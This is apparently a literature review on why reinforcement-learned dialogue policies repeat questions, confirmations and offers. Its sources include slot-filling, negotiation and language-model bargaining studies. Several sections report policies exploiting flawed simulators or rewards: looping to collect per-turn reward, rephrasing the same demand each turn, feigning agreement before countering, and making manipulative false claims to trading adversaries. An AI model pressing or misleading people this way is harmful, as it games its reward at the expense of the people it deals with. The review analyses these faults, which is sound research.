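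In the simplified film-search task, Li and colleagues observed that all the learned policies tended to ask for the critics' rating several times, which they attribute to the simulator's errors in that slot. Asking repeatedly fits the calculation and may well be the right choice within the simulator.

Repeating a question can make results worse when the user is unsure of the answer. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* took policies trained on a version of the same simulator and tested them with human subjects. To imitate people who half remember a film, the researchers gave the subjects cards with several values for a slot and let them choose any of them. One policy asked a subject for the critics' rating three times in a row and received 7.6, 7.9 and 7.7. The right film was seventh in the system's ranking before the first answer and below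 fortieth after the third. Asking again can average out independent recognition errors, but here the uncertainty came from the card, which stood in for the subject's memory, so repetition could not remove it.

Training with noise can still help. Li and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison by Lemon and Liu in which policies trained under high noise transferred better to other conditions than policies trained under low noise. A simulator can keep the noise and still let errors recur. At the start of each conversation, it could sample whether a mishearing will repeat for each slot, much as PyDial already samples its user parameters.

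### What a flat turn penalty cannot do

Each reward in the table subtracts a fixed amount per turn. *BBQ-Networks* includes this penalty "to encourage pithy exchanges", and it does favour short conversations. But the system loses as much for asking about the food for the first time as for asking about the area for the third time.

A designer could try to stop a policy from pressing by raising the penalty per turn. Against a user who yields with probability 0.2, each ask earns 20 × 0.2 = 4 points on average, so the penalty has to be more than 4 points. With that penalty, a conversation that needs five useful turns loses more than the 20 points it earns. The restaurant example from the start, with three questions and an offer, would barely break even. The laptop-shopping task in the PyDial benchmark has 11 slots the user can constrain, and for many of its goals the best policy would be to give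 up immediately. Lu and colleagues report a milder form of this trade-off from earlier work by Zhang and Stone, in which a higher penalty for questions made conversations shorter but less accurate.

Rewarding progress along the way does not necessarily help either. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) describes a standard way to do this. A function φ scores how promising each state is, and a turn that takes the system from state b to state b′ earns an extra γφ(b′) − φ(b). Each turn after the first subtracts the score that the previous turn added, so if φ is 0 at the end of the conversation, the discounted extras add up to −φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The method can speed up learning, but it does not change which policy is best, so if pressing was optimal before, it still is.

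To penalize a repeated turn more heavily, the reward has to depend on what the turn added. The simulator often has this information. When Lu and colleagues cut the failed *Zootopia* conversation into pieces for training, their program discarded everything after the user's first answer to the repeated question, because its test for a successful piece ruled out useless questions. The reward for the original conversation still subtracted one point for each of the seven questions, the same as for asking the time.

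## Repeated questions and confirmations in trained slot-filling policies

Few studies print enough detail to show whether trained policies repeat themselves in practice. An early exception is *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005). Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three simulated users from the same recordings, trained a policy on each, and tested each policy on the simulated users the others were trained on.

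### Three simulated users from one set of recordings

The recordings were 697 conversations from Communicator, a collection in which 97 people booked travel with four hand-built systems. All three simulated users work with dialogue acts, and their replies come from probabilities estimated from these recordings:

- **Bigram** looks only at the system's latest act and replies as often in each way as people in the recordings did after that act.
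- **Levin** allows only selected pairs of act and reply. After a request for a slot, for example, it needs the probability that the user gives the answer and the probability that the user adds n further items.
- **Pietquin** extends Levin with a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

The policy had to fill and confirm four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. In each turn, the system could request each slot, confirm it explicitly ("Do you want to fly to London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning the value in passing, or leave it out. Excluding the turn that leaves out all four slots, there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 combinations, and hanging up is the 256th action.

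The reward was 20 for filling and confirming all four slots, minus one for each system action, with a discount factor of 0.9. There was no penalty for failure, so stalling could not raise the return. Schatzmann and colleagues trained each policy by Q-learning for 100,000 cycles. Training for a million cycles did not change the policies, so too little training is unlikely to explain their behavior.

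### Four questions at once

Like the policies in the 2006 survey described earlier, all three opened by requesting every slot in one turn. On average across all states, they requested more than 90% of the slots still unknown, while the hand-built systems requested between 24% and 43%.

The reward subtracts one point per turn however many slots the turn mentions, so it favours mentioning several at once. The simulated users were too cooperative to discourage this. Schatzmann and colleagues did not test the policies on people.

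Packing many acts into each turn did more harm in a later policy, one of several that *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) compared on MultiWOZ tasks with an agenda-based simulator. The paper attributes the packing to the turn penalty. The policy's conversations averaged only 2.99 turns, and 28.9% of them succeeded.

Asking a user too many questions at once is a different fault from repeating a question. An overly cooperative simulated user can lead to both, but a policy that asks for everything at once may never need to repeat a question.

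### Confirmations that drew no reply

Schatzmann and colleagues compared the policies with a score that gives 25 points for each filled slot and another 25 for each confirmed slot, and subtracts one point per system action. The Bigram policy averaged 129.9 on its own simulated user, 20% more than the best hand-built system had scored in the recordings (108.2). The same policy averaged 62.9 on the Pietquin user.

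The difference came from implicit confirmations. In many states the Bigram policy only confirmed slots implicitly, without asking a question. In the recordings, people had often replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, such as "Flying to London. On which day?" The Bigram model learned that replies follow implicit confirmations, but it could not learn that a confirmation on its own may get no reply. It therefore also replied to "Flying to London" alone, so the policy trained on it never needed another way to get a slot confirmed.

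The Levin and Pietquin users are much less likely to reply to an implicit confirmation, especially a correct one. This is reasonable, since a person who hears the right city has nothing to correct. But the policy relied on the reply, and with the Pietquin user it could spend several turns confirming slots without getting one.

The state representation makes this worse. If the user says nothing, the slot is still marked as known, so the state doesn't change and the policy chooses the same action again. If the user had only a 0.1 probability of replying each time (an invented figure), the policy would make the same confirmation ten times on average. This repetition follows from the published states. The paper attributes the low score to long conversations but does not report how many turns the policy spent repeating confirmations.

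This repetition lost points with the Pietquin user, so the policy was not exploiting that user. It had adapted to one simulated user's mistake, and that adaptation led to repetition when the user changed. Tests on the Bigram user alone would have missed the problem, since all three policies scored about the same with that user. The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin users also performed well on users they had not trained with.

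### What the study had ruled out by hand

The researchers barred these policies from requesting a slot whose value was already known, so none of them could repeat a question the user had already answered. The policies also couldn't confirm an unknown slot, or request or confirm a slot that was already confirmed. Once every slot was confirmed, the system could only hang up.

The rules were meant to make learning manageable. With 81 states and 256 actions, there are 20,736 state-action pairs to learn about. The rules leave two options for an unknown slot, three for a known slot and one for a confirmed slot, which reduces the number of pairs to (2 + 3 + 1)⁴ = 1,296. (In each state the hang-up replaces the empty turn, so the count is unaffected.) The restrictions are sensible, but because of them the experiment cannot show whether a policy would have learned by itself to stop asking for a known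 slot. The policy could repeat itself only by asking or confirming again when the user had not given or confirmed the value.

Schatzmann and colleagues also compared the learned policies with 643 recorded conversations. They measured how closely the system's acts in each conversation resembled each policy, and whether conversations with closer matches scored higher. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, which is some evidence that the policies were not merely exploiting errors in the simulated users. But the learned policies differed from every strategy in the recordings, so the recordings could not show how people would react to four questions at once or to a string of bare confirmations.

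### Loops in later policies

Takanobu and colleagues show a conversation in which a trained policy gets stuck. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps. The simulated user asks for a hotel's address and area, but the system gives only the address. When the user asks for the area again, the system gives the hotel's name. The same question and answer then repeat until the conversation fails.

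The policy gained nothing from this loop. Its reward was 80 for success and −40 for failure, minus one per turn, and giving the area would have let the user move on to the booking. The policy's state included the user's latest act, which showed that the user wanted the area. The rest of the state (the last system act, the values collected so far and the number of database matches) stays the same once the loop begins. This can explain why the policy kept giving the wrong answer, but not why it first gave it.

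The paper does not count such loops. The PPO policy succeeded in 59.1% of its conversations and averaged 9.83 turns, compared with 86.5% and 7.64 turns for the paper's proposed method. The paper also reports that most conversations longer than 11 turns failed, but a long conversation does not necessarily contain a loop.

Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well*, did count them. They define a loop dialogue as one in which the same pair of state and action occurs at least twice:

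(sₜ, aₜ) = (sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ) for some turn t and some n > 0

In one example, a system keeps asking, "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" while the user keeps answering that it wants details on that restaurant.

The study examined why the method of Takanobu and colleagues worked. Alongside the policy, the method trains a second network, the reward estimator, to give high values to state-action pairs that occur in human conversations and low values to those the policy produces. The two networks train in alternation, so if the policy starts to overuse an act, the estimator lowers that act's value.

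When Shimoyama and colleagues removed the part that lowers the values, the estimator learned to give high positive values to anything found in the human conversations, and the policy could collect such a value again by repeating the act. Suppose every turn earns the same reward r. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they list for their own method, eight turns total about 7.7r and 40 turns, the study's limit, about 33r (calculated from the settings). A policy trained on such a reward gains more by prolonging the conversation than by finishing the task.

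The researchers ran each method with five random seeds for 50 epochs and tested it after every epoch in 1,000 conversations with an agenda-based simulator. Without the correction, the number of loop dialogues rose during training and conversations became longer. Both fell with the correction and with a third method, which subtracted 30,000 points for a repeated pair. The paper shows the counts only in a chart.

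This is the clearest evidence among the studies discussed here that training can increase repetition against a scripted user. The fault was mainly in the reward function, which rewarded every turn, but the policy could accumulate reward this way only because the simulated user kept replying. The experiment does not show that the usual reward, with points for success and a penalty per turn, produces loops. The third method also estimated its reward differently, so the penalty may not account for all of that method's improvement.

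The definition also misses some repetition. In the restaurant example from the start, the system asks for the area three times. The state has changed by the second request because the user has just named the area. The state and action both match an earlier turn only at the third request. A policy that asked every question twice could therefore have no loop dialogues.

### Loops without a trained policy

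Loops can occur without reinforcement learning. The demonstration system in *ConvLab-2* uses a hand-written policy, but the paper's analysis tool still finds conversations in which the simulated user repeats a request until the turn limit. In the hotel domain, 53% of the acts that caused loops were requests for the phone number, 21% for the postcode and 14% for the address.

A likely cause is the component that turns sentences into dialogue acts. When the user asked for a hotel's phone number, it misread 26% of the requests as asking for a restaurant's number and another 26% as asking for an attraction's. The policy would then have answered a question the user had not asked.

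A simulated user can also start repeating itself. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) trained both the dialogue system and the simulated user, and found that after reinforcement learning the user less often repeated information it had already given. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) used a language model as the user and added every turn to the prompt for the next one. Repetitive turns in the prompt made the model more likely to generate more of them.

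### Telling the causes apart

A repeated question in a log can therefore have several causes. Repeating the question may raise the return, as in the experiment by Shimoyama and colleagues. Repeated requests for the critics' rating may also have raised it in the film-search task described earlier, because another answer could correct an error. But the policy may not have finished training, may not have tried the better act often enough, or may have a state that does not record that the question was already asked.

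The effects of unfinished training are easy to mistake for a learned habit. In *What Does The User Want* (2021), Geishauser, Hu and colleagues tested two policies on people after only 200 training dialogues, using 400 conversations per policy. One policy had been trained with an extra reward for questions that gained new information. With the simulated user, the two policies earned similar average rewards, 12.9 and 11.7. With people, the policy with the extra reward succeeded 71% of the time and averaged 6.5 turns, against 43% and 8.1 turns for the other. People also rated it higher for asking for information when necessary (3.8 against 3.0). That rating does not specifically measure redundant questions, because a system can also score badly by failing to ask.

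In the same study, Geishauser and colleagues also compared their policy's success in the Cambridge restaurant task with and without a filter that blocks unreasonable acts. More training removed much of the difference. After 400 training dialogues, the policy succeeded 99.8% of the time with the filter and 86.8% without it. After 4,000, the rates were 99.9% and 98.0%.

Longer training helps less if the policy rarely reaches the states where it needs to learn. Ai, Tetreault and Litman found signs of this in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, which studied a physics tutoring system that learned when to give students strong or weak feedback. They generated 40,000 conversations with each of three simulated students. The student modelled closely on recordings seldom led the system into the 25.8% of possible states that the recordings lacked. A student that gave the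 four kinds of answer with equal probability explored the states more evenly. In one comparison, the policy trained with this student met the target in 390 of 500 test conversations, against 222 for the policy trained with the realistic student, even though both were tested with the realistic student. The study did not look at repetition, but it shows how a policy can learn some actions poorly even after many conversations.

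The information in the state may also explain repeated questions in older work. *Learning More Effective Dialogue Strategies Using Limited Dialogue Move Features* (Frampton and Lemon, 2006) reports that earlier research on trained slot-filling policies had used only information about the slots. By contrast, the policy in *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019) had access to the number of clarifying questions asked so far, both in the whole conversation and for the current request.

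Changing the training should have different effects depending on which cause is responsible. The table lists the expected effects, which are inferred from how each cause works, not from a study.

| Cause of the repetition | With more training of the same kind | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating raises the return | It persists or increases | Retraining with a user or reward that makes repeating lose points |
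| Training is unfinished | It decreases | More training |
| The policy has rarely tried the better act | It may persist | Making the policy try that act in the states where it repeats |
| The state hides the repetition | It may persist | Adding the number of requests to the state and retraining |
| Another component misunderstands the user | It may persist, and a hand-written policy may repeat too | Giving the policy the user's true dialogue acts |

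A quicker check, which needs no retraining, is to stop the conversation just before the repeated act, substitute a useful act, and let the policy continue from there. After many such runs with the same simulated user, the average discounted return can be compared with the return from repeating. If the useful act gives a higher return, the policy has missed a better option and the repetition is not an exploit. If repeating gives a higher return, it is the better choice under that simulator and reward, though it may still be a legitimate attempt to correct an error.

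For the hotel loop, the useful act is to give the area. For the seven questions about *Zootopia* in the study by Lu and colleagues, the useful act is to ask for something still missing or try to book. Neither paper reports such a test, and none of the studies above reports what share of a trained policy's questions were redundant.

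## Repeated offers in trained negotiation policies

A policy has little reason to press in slot-filling, where the user and the system usually share a goal. Negotiators have different goals, so a simulated negotiator needs a rule for accepting offers, and training rewards a policy for finding whatever satisfies that rule. After a refusal, the policy has typically lost only a turn and can make the same offer again. If the simulated negotiator lowers its demands with each refusal and never walks out, repeating the offer is a good strategy.

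People also hold to a price when they bargain, so pressing is not always a fault in a negotiation policy. It is a fault when the policy's training partner gave in too easily, and the policy therefore holds out longer than is worthwhile with people.

### The same demand in other words

The most direct evidence comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which two negotiators divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole set, and scored the value of the items it received. Both scored zero if they entered different deals at the end, or if they stopped without a deal, which they could do after ten turns.

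The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They kept one copy fixed and trained another against it by reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated negotiations. They also tried rollouts, a planning method in which the network generates ten possible replies, simulates five continuations of each and sends the reply with the highest expected score. Finally, they tested each version with the imitation network and with people, who believed they were negotiating with another person. The scores below count a negotiation without a deal as zero.

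| Version | Score with the imitation network | Deals with the imitation network | Score with people | People's own score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version that used both methods scored higher and reached more deals with the imitation network, but it reached far fewer deals with people. Lewis and colleagues observed that the score-maximising versions were prone to "simply rephrasing the same demand each turn", which worked better on the imitation network than on people. People often preferred to get no points rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent, and the imitation network did not capture this well.

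Negotiating harder with people did not raise the average score. The version with both methods averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, against 6.2 for imitation alone, but it reached so many fewer deals that its overall average was slightly lower (4.6 against 4.7). The people it negotiated with averaged 4.2 points, against 5.8 for those who negotiated with the imitation-only version.

Lewis and colleagues do not count the repeated demands, and their share of negotiations without a deal includes those in which the two sides entered different deals. Conversation length would not have revealed the problem either, because the version with both methods averaged 7.2 turns with people, not far from the 6.6 that two people averaged with each other. The version with imitation alone averaged 5.3 turns with people.

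Rollouts without reinforcement learning also lowered the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal, though by less. Planning against an inaccurate model of the partner can therefore cause some of the same problems as training against one.

In one printed conversation, pressing left both sides better off. The network offered a person all three balls in return for the hat and the book. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The network then demanded the hat and the book again in different words, and the person accepted. The network got 10 points and the person got 6, compared with 4 and 3 under the person's proposal. Counting repeated demands therefore would not by itself show which ones did harm.

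The networks also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human data, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, when the other side rarely kept bargaining. So the trained networks may have used them to get their offers accepted.

The partner in this experiment had learned its replies from people, but it stayed fixed during training, as a scripted user does. The policy could therefore exploit any weakness in its replies throughout training. Learning from human conversations does not remove such weaknesses if few of the people faced an opponent who repeated the same demand every turn. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but it cannot show how often policies trained on scripted users press.

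Zhang, Liao and colleagues later used the same negotiation data for a policy that predicts the counterpart's next act before choosing its own (*Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness*, 2020). The reward was still only the value of the items obtained, so repeating a demand reduced it only if doing so led to a worse deal or no deal.

### Users who yield after enough arguments

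In *Reinforcement Learning of Argumentation Dialogue Policies in Negotiation*, Georgila and Traum (2011) trained policies on simulated users that followed a hand-written rule for giving way. In the scenario, a florist and a grocer share a shop and have to agree on its temperature. The florist wants it low to keep the flowers fresh, and the grocer wants it high for the customers' comfort. The simulated users chose their types of dialogue act using probabilities estimated from 15 short human dialogues, and followed hand-written rules for which temperature to support.

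The grocer came in three versions:

- The **individualist** supports a high temperature until a counter reaches 4, and then supports a middle one. Each argument from the florist for a low or middle temperature adds 1 to the counter, and each argument for a high one subtracts 4.
- The **collectivist** always supports a middle temperature.
- The **altruist** starts by supporting a middle temperature and switches to a low one after enough arguments for it, under the same kind of counter.

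Georgila and Traum trained one florist policy against each of three grocers, then tested each policy in 2,000 simulated dialogues with each grocer. They did the same with the roles reversed. A florist policy earned 800 points for a low temperature, 400 for a middle one and −800 otherwise, and lost 10 points for each act by either side.

The policy trained on the individualist learned to keep arguing until the grocer yielded. Before the penalty for acts, it averaged 398.8 points with that grocer, which corresponds to agreement on a middle temperature in all but about two of the 2,000 dialogues. Under the rule, each of those agreements required at least four arguments. The policies trained on the other two grocers failed with the individualist in about 84% of dialogues.

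The trained policy persisted by repeating arguments, though not necessarily offers. The coded act for an argument records only which temperature it supports, so four different reasons for a middle temperature move the counter as far as the same reason given four times. The policy's state has no count of arguments either, but it does record which temperature the grocer last supported, so the policy can keep arguing until that changes.

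The policy trained on the individualist also reached agreement with the collectivist, who wanted a middle temperature from the start. But these dialogues averaged 16.6 acts, compared with 11.5 for the policy trained on the collectivist. Georgila and Traum do not break down the extra acts, but some may have been needless arguments, which would not have made any of the simulated grocers leave the negotiation.

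The florist policy did not learn the same exploit against the altruist. It settled for a middle temperature, although a few more arguments would have won a low one. Georgila and Traum suspect that the penalty for each act discouraged further arguments. This is doubtful unless discounting was strong, because the extra 400 points would offset the penalty for 40 more acts, and the whole negotiation with the individualist took only about 20. Another possible cause is that the altruist accepted middle offers so readily that few training dialogues reached the fourth argument.

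Georgila and Traum's earlier study, *Learning Culture-Specific Dialogue Models from Non Culture-Specific Data*, used simulated users who never compromised. A florist policy trained and tested with such a grocer gave in in 1,464 of 2,000 dialogues and reached no agreement in the other 536. The equivalent grocer policy reached no agreement in any of its 2,000 dialogues. A policy gains nothing by pressing a user who never yields, but these results don't show how long each policy tried. Georgila and Traum call their metric crude because it doesn't show what happens during a dialogue.

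*Reinforcement Learning of Two-Issue Negotiation Dialogue Policies* (Georgila, 2013) extended the design to two people planning a party, who have to agree on the food and the day. Georgila generated training dialogues by having hand-written negotiators talk to each other, then learned policies from those dialogues. A counterpart became ready to yield when its argument counter reached 3, provided the arguments were strong. Weak arguments also raised the counter but never changed the counterpart's behaviour.

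Policies with strong arguments averaged about 214 points, against about 165 for their counterparts. They used around 7.5 acts in two turns, so a policy could have given three arguments and made an offer without waiting for a reply. Policies with weak arguments used between 7.6 and 9.1 acts, rather than arguing until the 40-turn limit, and usually secured a trade-off in which each side got its way on the issue it cared about more.

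Georgila also gave the policy one point for every act it took, which rewards delay. Adding one act before a deal worth 214 points earns 1 point but postpones the deal, so it raises the total discounted reward only if the discount factor, which Georgila does not give, is above about 0.995. The short dialogues show that the policies did not stall, though the reward could have encouraged it.

A fixed counterpart also cannot change its approach when the policy is stubborn. In *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014) note that people may change strategy to punish an arrogant negotiator. They instead trained both sides together and included in the state the number of times the current offer had been rejected, from 0 to 4. Their experiment measured how well the learning algorithms converged,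 not how often the policies repeated an offer.

### When the counterpart may stop trading

In related work, the counterpart could punish manipulation. *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2015) describes earlier agents that learned to manipulate their adversaries in a simple trading game with statements such as "I really need wheat". The adversary uses such statements to estimate what the agent wants, so a false one can mislead it.

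*Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014) gave every manipulative move by an agent an additional 10% chance of being caught. An adversary who caught the agent would no longer trade with it. The agent still learned to win an additional 4.5% of games against a strong rule-based adversary.

Refusing to trade has the same effect as hanging up. As in the earlier persistence calculation, it may not stop the repeated offers if the expected gain from each move is large enough.

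The win rate does not show whether the agent repeated a false claim or a refused trade. In the 2015 study, Efstathiou and Lemon made every trading move change the adversary's model of the agent, so a second identical proposal could have a different effect from the first. This is impossible with a simulated user that keeps no record of earlier offers.

### Language-model negotiators in 2026

Researchers have recently trained language models to bargain in ordinary sentences, but often still against a fixed counterpart. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a seller run by the same base model. The program blocked any sale below the seller's private cost so that the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes.

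With budget B, seller's cost C and final price P, the buyer's reward for a deal was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When a mutually beneficial deal was possible, the buyer earned a reward of 1 for paying the seller's cost and 0 for paying the full budget. No deal also earned 0, and exceeding the budget or breaking the required format earned −1. The reward had no penalty per turn, so a refused offer did not directly lower it. Until the turn limit got close, repeating an offer was worthwhile if it had any chance of being accepted and the buyer had no better offer to make.

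The buyer learned to bargain hard. Before training, it opened close to its full budget. Its opening offers fell sharply during the first 12 training iterations, and many negotiations ended in deadlock between iterations 12 and 20, so this seller did not simply give way to low offers. The buyer later recovered, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. But the measures they tracked (reward, savings, opening price, deals and budget violations) do not compare one offer with the next, so they cannot show whether the buyer repeated itself during the deadlocks.

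Training can also make a negotiator too ready to agree. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the available gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed, stronger model then brought the number of deals back up, but the models lost some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

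They also ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models without further training. The most successful model opened with an aggressive price and then conceded enough to close the deal. It got the largest share of the gains and the most deals, so holding to the opening price was not the best strategy in that tournament. They measured how quickly each negotiator conceded, which would help identify one that keeps making almost the same offer.

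A limit on messages can also give a seller reason not to repeat an offer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) has a language-model seller negotiate with several buyers whose budgets are hidden, and gives it too few messages to pursue every conversation to its end. In one example, the seller quotes its list price of $34.99 to one buyer and then to another. This repeats the offer without pressing, because the second buyer had not refused it. The first buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 after hearing the price, still below the seller's cost of $18.75. Quoting $34.99 to that buyer again would use a message that the seller could send to a third buyer it had not yet approached.

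These experiments show that training can make a model bargain more or less firmly, depending on the reward and the counterpart. None of the results establishes that a language-model negotiator learned to repeat a refused offer.

### A buyer who concedes a fixed sum

Scripted concession rules are still in use. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a freight price negotiator in which fixed rules calculate every figure and an optional language model only writes the sentences. The rules make the negotiator predictable for its owner, but a policy trained against such rules could learn to predict it too.

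Suppose a policy sells a used bicycle that cost £50. The scripted buyer can pay up to £100 and opens with a bid of £60. Each time the policy refuses and asks for £100, the buyer raises the bid by £10. The policy earns one point per pound of profit and loses one point per turn, with no discounting.

| Buyer's current bid | Refusals so far | Seller's points if it accepts now |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | 0 | 9 |
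| £70 | 1 | 18 |
| £80 | 2 | 27 |
| £90 | 3 | 36 |
| £100 | 4 | 45 |

Each time the seller refuses, the buyer raises its bid by £10 and the seller loses one point, so the best policy asks for £100 four times and then accepts the buyer's bid of £100. Lowering the price would not help, because the buyer's next bid does not depend on what the seller asks.

A learner can find this sequence much more easily than the one for the user who accepts only on the fifth offer, where the first repetitions earned nothing. A single random refusal, followed by accepting the next bid, raises the score from 9 to 18, and each further refusal raises it again.

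Now a real buyer bids £60, hears £100, raises the bid to £70, hears £100 again and leaves. The seller makes no profit and has used two turns, so it scores −2. Accepting £70 would have earned the seller 18 points, and the buyer would have got a bicycle for £30 less than their limit.

Adding such buyers to training does not necessarily change the policy. If a share q of buyers leave after the second refusal and the rest follow the script, holding out for £100 earns 45(1 − q) − 2q points on average, or 45 − 47q. Accepting £70 always earns 18. Holding out is better until q exceeds 27/47, or about 57%, so a policy trained on this mixture would still ask for £100 four times even if half the buyers walked out.

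## How people respond when a system repeats itself

Whether the bicycle seller should hold out for £100 depends on how many buyers walk away, which has to be measured with real people. The experiment by Lewis and colleagues gives a rough idea of how people respond to repeated demands. They made far fewer deals with the most demanding network than with the one that only imitated people. Researchers have studied repeated questions more closely, because telephone systems often have to ask again after mishearing an answer. Much of that work dates from the early 2000s, so its recognition error rates are out of date, but people's reactions to a repeated question have probably changed less.

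### Asking again after a failure to understand

In a non-understanding, the system gets no interpretation of what the caller said, whereas in a misunderstanding it gets a wrong one and may not detect the error. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) compared ten ways to continue after a non-understanding. Forty-six people phoned RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms, and each attempted up to ten bookings. For one group, the system picked one of the ten strategies at random. For the other, a human who could hear the caller picked one within a second or two.

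An attempt counted as a recovery if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn. The table shows the recovery rates for eight of the strategies when the strategy was chosen at random.

| What the system did | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explained the state of the booking and the possible answers | 58.5% |
| Repeated its question | 49.2% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
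| Repeated its question in more words | 37.7% |
| Only reported that it had not understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

Choosing strategies at random makes the comparison fair, but the system used each one fewer than 100 times, so small differences mean little. Repeating the question did significantly better than asking the caller to repeat the answer.

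The high rate for moving on shows only that the system understood the answer to a different question. It may never have obtained the missing detail. In the paper's example, the system stops asking whether the caller wants a small or a large room and suggests a particular room instead. That works only where the task can continue without the detail. Opfermann and Pitsch (2017) nevertheless report from earlier studies that task-related questions brought better user experiences and more recoveries than announcing the failure.

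Asking the caller to repeat improved from 33.7% to 53.0% when the human made the choice. It was the strategy the human used most, and the only one that improved significantly. Bohus and Rudnicky's explanation is that a second try helps when a door slammed during the first, but not when the caller used words outside the system's grammar. The result shows that a better choice existed, but because the human could hear the caller, it doesn't show that a policy could learn to make that choice from the information a system has.

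The informed choices raised non-native speakers' task completion to 57.4%, from 31.6% with random choices, while native speakers completed 85.2% of their tasks either way. A simulator leaves out this benefit if it gives every repeated question the same chance of success, whatever went wrong the first time.

### How people answer the second time

A caller who hears a question again often cannot tell why. *Labeling Corrections and Aware Sites in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hirschberg, Swerts and Litman, 2001) includes a conversation with TOOT, a telephone system for train information. The caller asks for a train from Baltimore to New York City on Sunday evening. TOOT mishears this and asks which city the caller wants to go to. TOOT has not asked this before, but the caller has already named the city.

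The caller's second "New York City" is a correction, a turn in which the user tries to repair an earlier error. Corrections made up 29% of the 2,328 user turns recorded from 39 students. The system got task information wrong in 53% of corrections, compared with 21% of other turns.

*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) used the same recordings to compare how each speaker's corrections and other turns sounded. Corrections lasted 1.16 seconds longer on average, were louder, reached a higher pitch and followed longer pauses. Two of the researchers listened for hyperarticulation, which is slow, loud, exaggerated speech, and heard it in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns.

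The recogniser misrecognised 70% of the hyperarticulated corrections, but it also misrecognised 52% of the other corrections, so exaggerated speech only partly explains the errors. Litman and colleagues cited work suggesting that recognisers were already becoming less vulnerable to it.

Some callers had to correct the same error several times. The first three columns below come from the study, and the last is calculated from the counts.

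| Correction of the same error | Number | Error rate | Followed by another correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 | 43% | 46% |
| Second | 143 | 57% | 59% |
| Third | 84 | 63% | 58% |
| Fourth | 49 | 51% | 51% |
| Fifth | 25 | 60% | 60% |

The values in the last two columns are close, which suggests that participants nearly always tried again when a correction failed. They were completing assigned tasks, so ordinary callers may be less persistent.

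If a system had an independent 21% chance of mishearing each answer, it would mishear three in a row 0.9% of the time. With TOOT's error rates (21% for other turns, then 43% and 57% for the first two corrections), the figure is about 5%. This estimate is rough, partly because callers whom the recogniser understood badly probably made more of the later corrections. It still supports the earlier point that a simulator with independent errors makes asking again look more useful than it is.

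The wording of a request also affects the reply. When TOOT rejected a turn and asked the caller to repeat it, 59% of corrections were simple repetitions, compared with 32% after a misrecognition. The recogniser got at least one word wrong in 45% of repetitions and 72% of paraphrases, though the paraphrases were nearly twice as long. In RoomLine, however, only 31% of callers repeated themselves when asked to. When the system chose its response at random, Bohus and Rudnicky found no significant difference in recovery between repeating and rephrasing.

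### Extra questions that people preferred

TOOT also provides some of the best evidence for asking twice. One version asked for one item at a time and checked each answer explicitly ("Do you want to go to Chicago?"). A second let callers volunteer information and mentioned in passing what it had recognised. A third let the caller lead and confirmed nothing.

| Version | Turns per task | Corrections per task | Satisfaction (out of 40) |
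|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 13.4 | 1.3 | 31.25 |
| Confirmation in passing | 11.7 | 4.6 | 24 |
| No confirmation | 16.2 | 7.1 | 22.1 |

People preferred the version that confirmed explicitly to the one that confirmed in passing, although it took 1.7 more turns. If both completed the task, a reward of 20 minus the number of turns would rank the explicit version lower. Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, had likewise concluded from TOOT that users liked strategies that made tasks longer but reduced misrecognitions and corrections. The versions also differed in who took the initiative, so the confirmations alone may not explain the preference.

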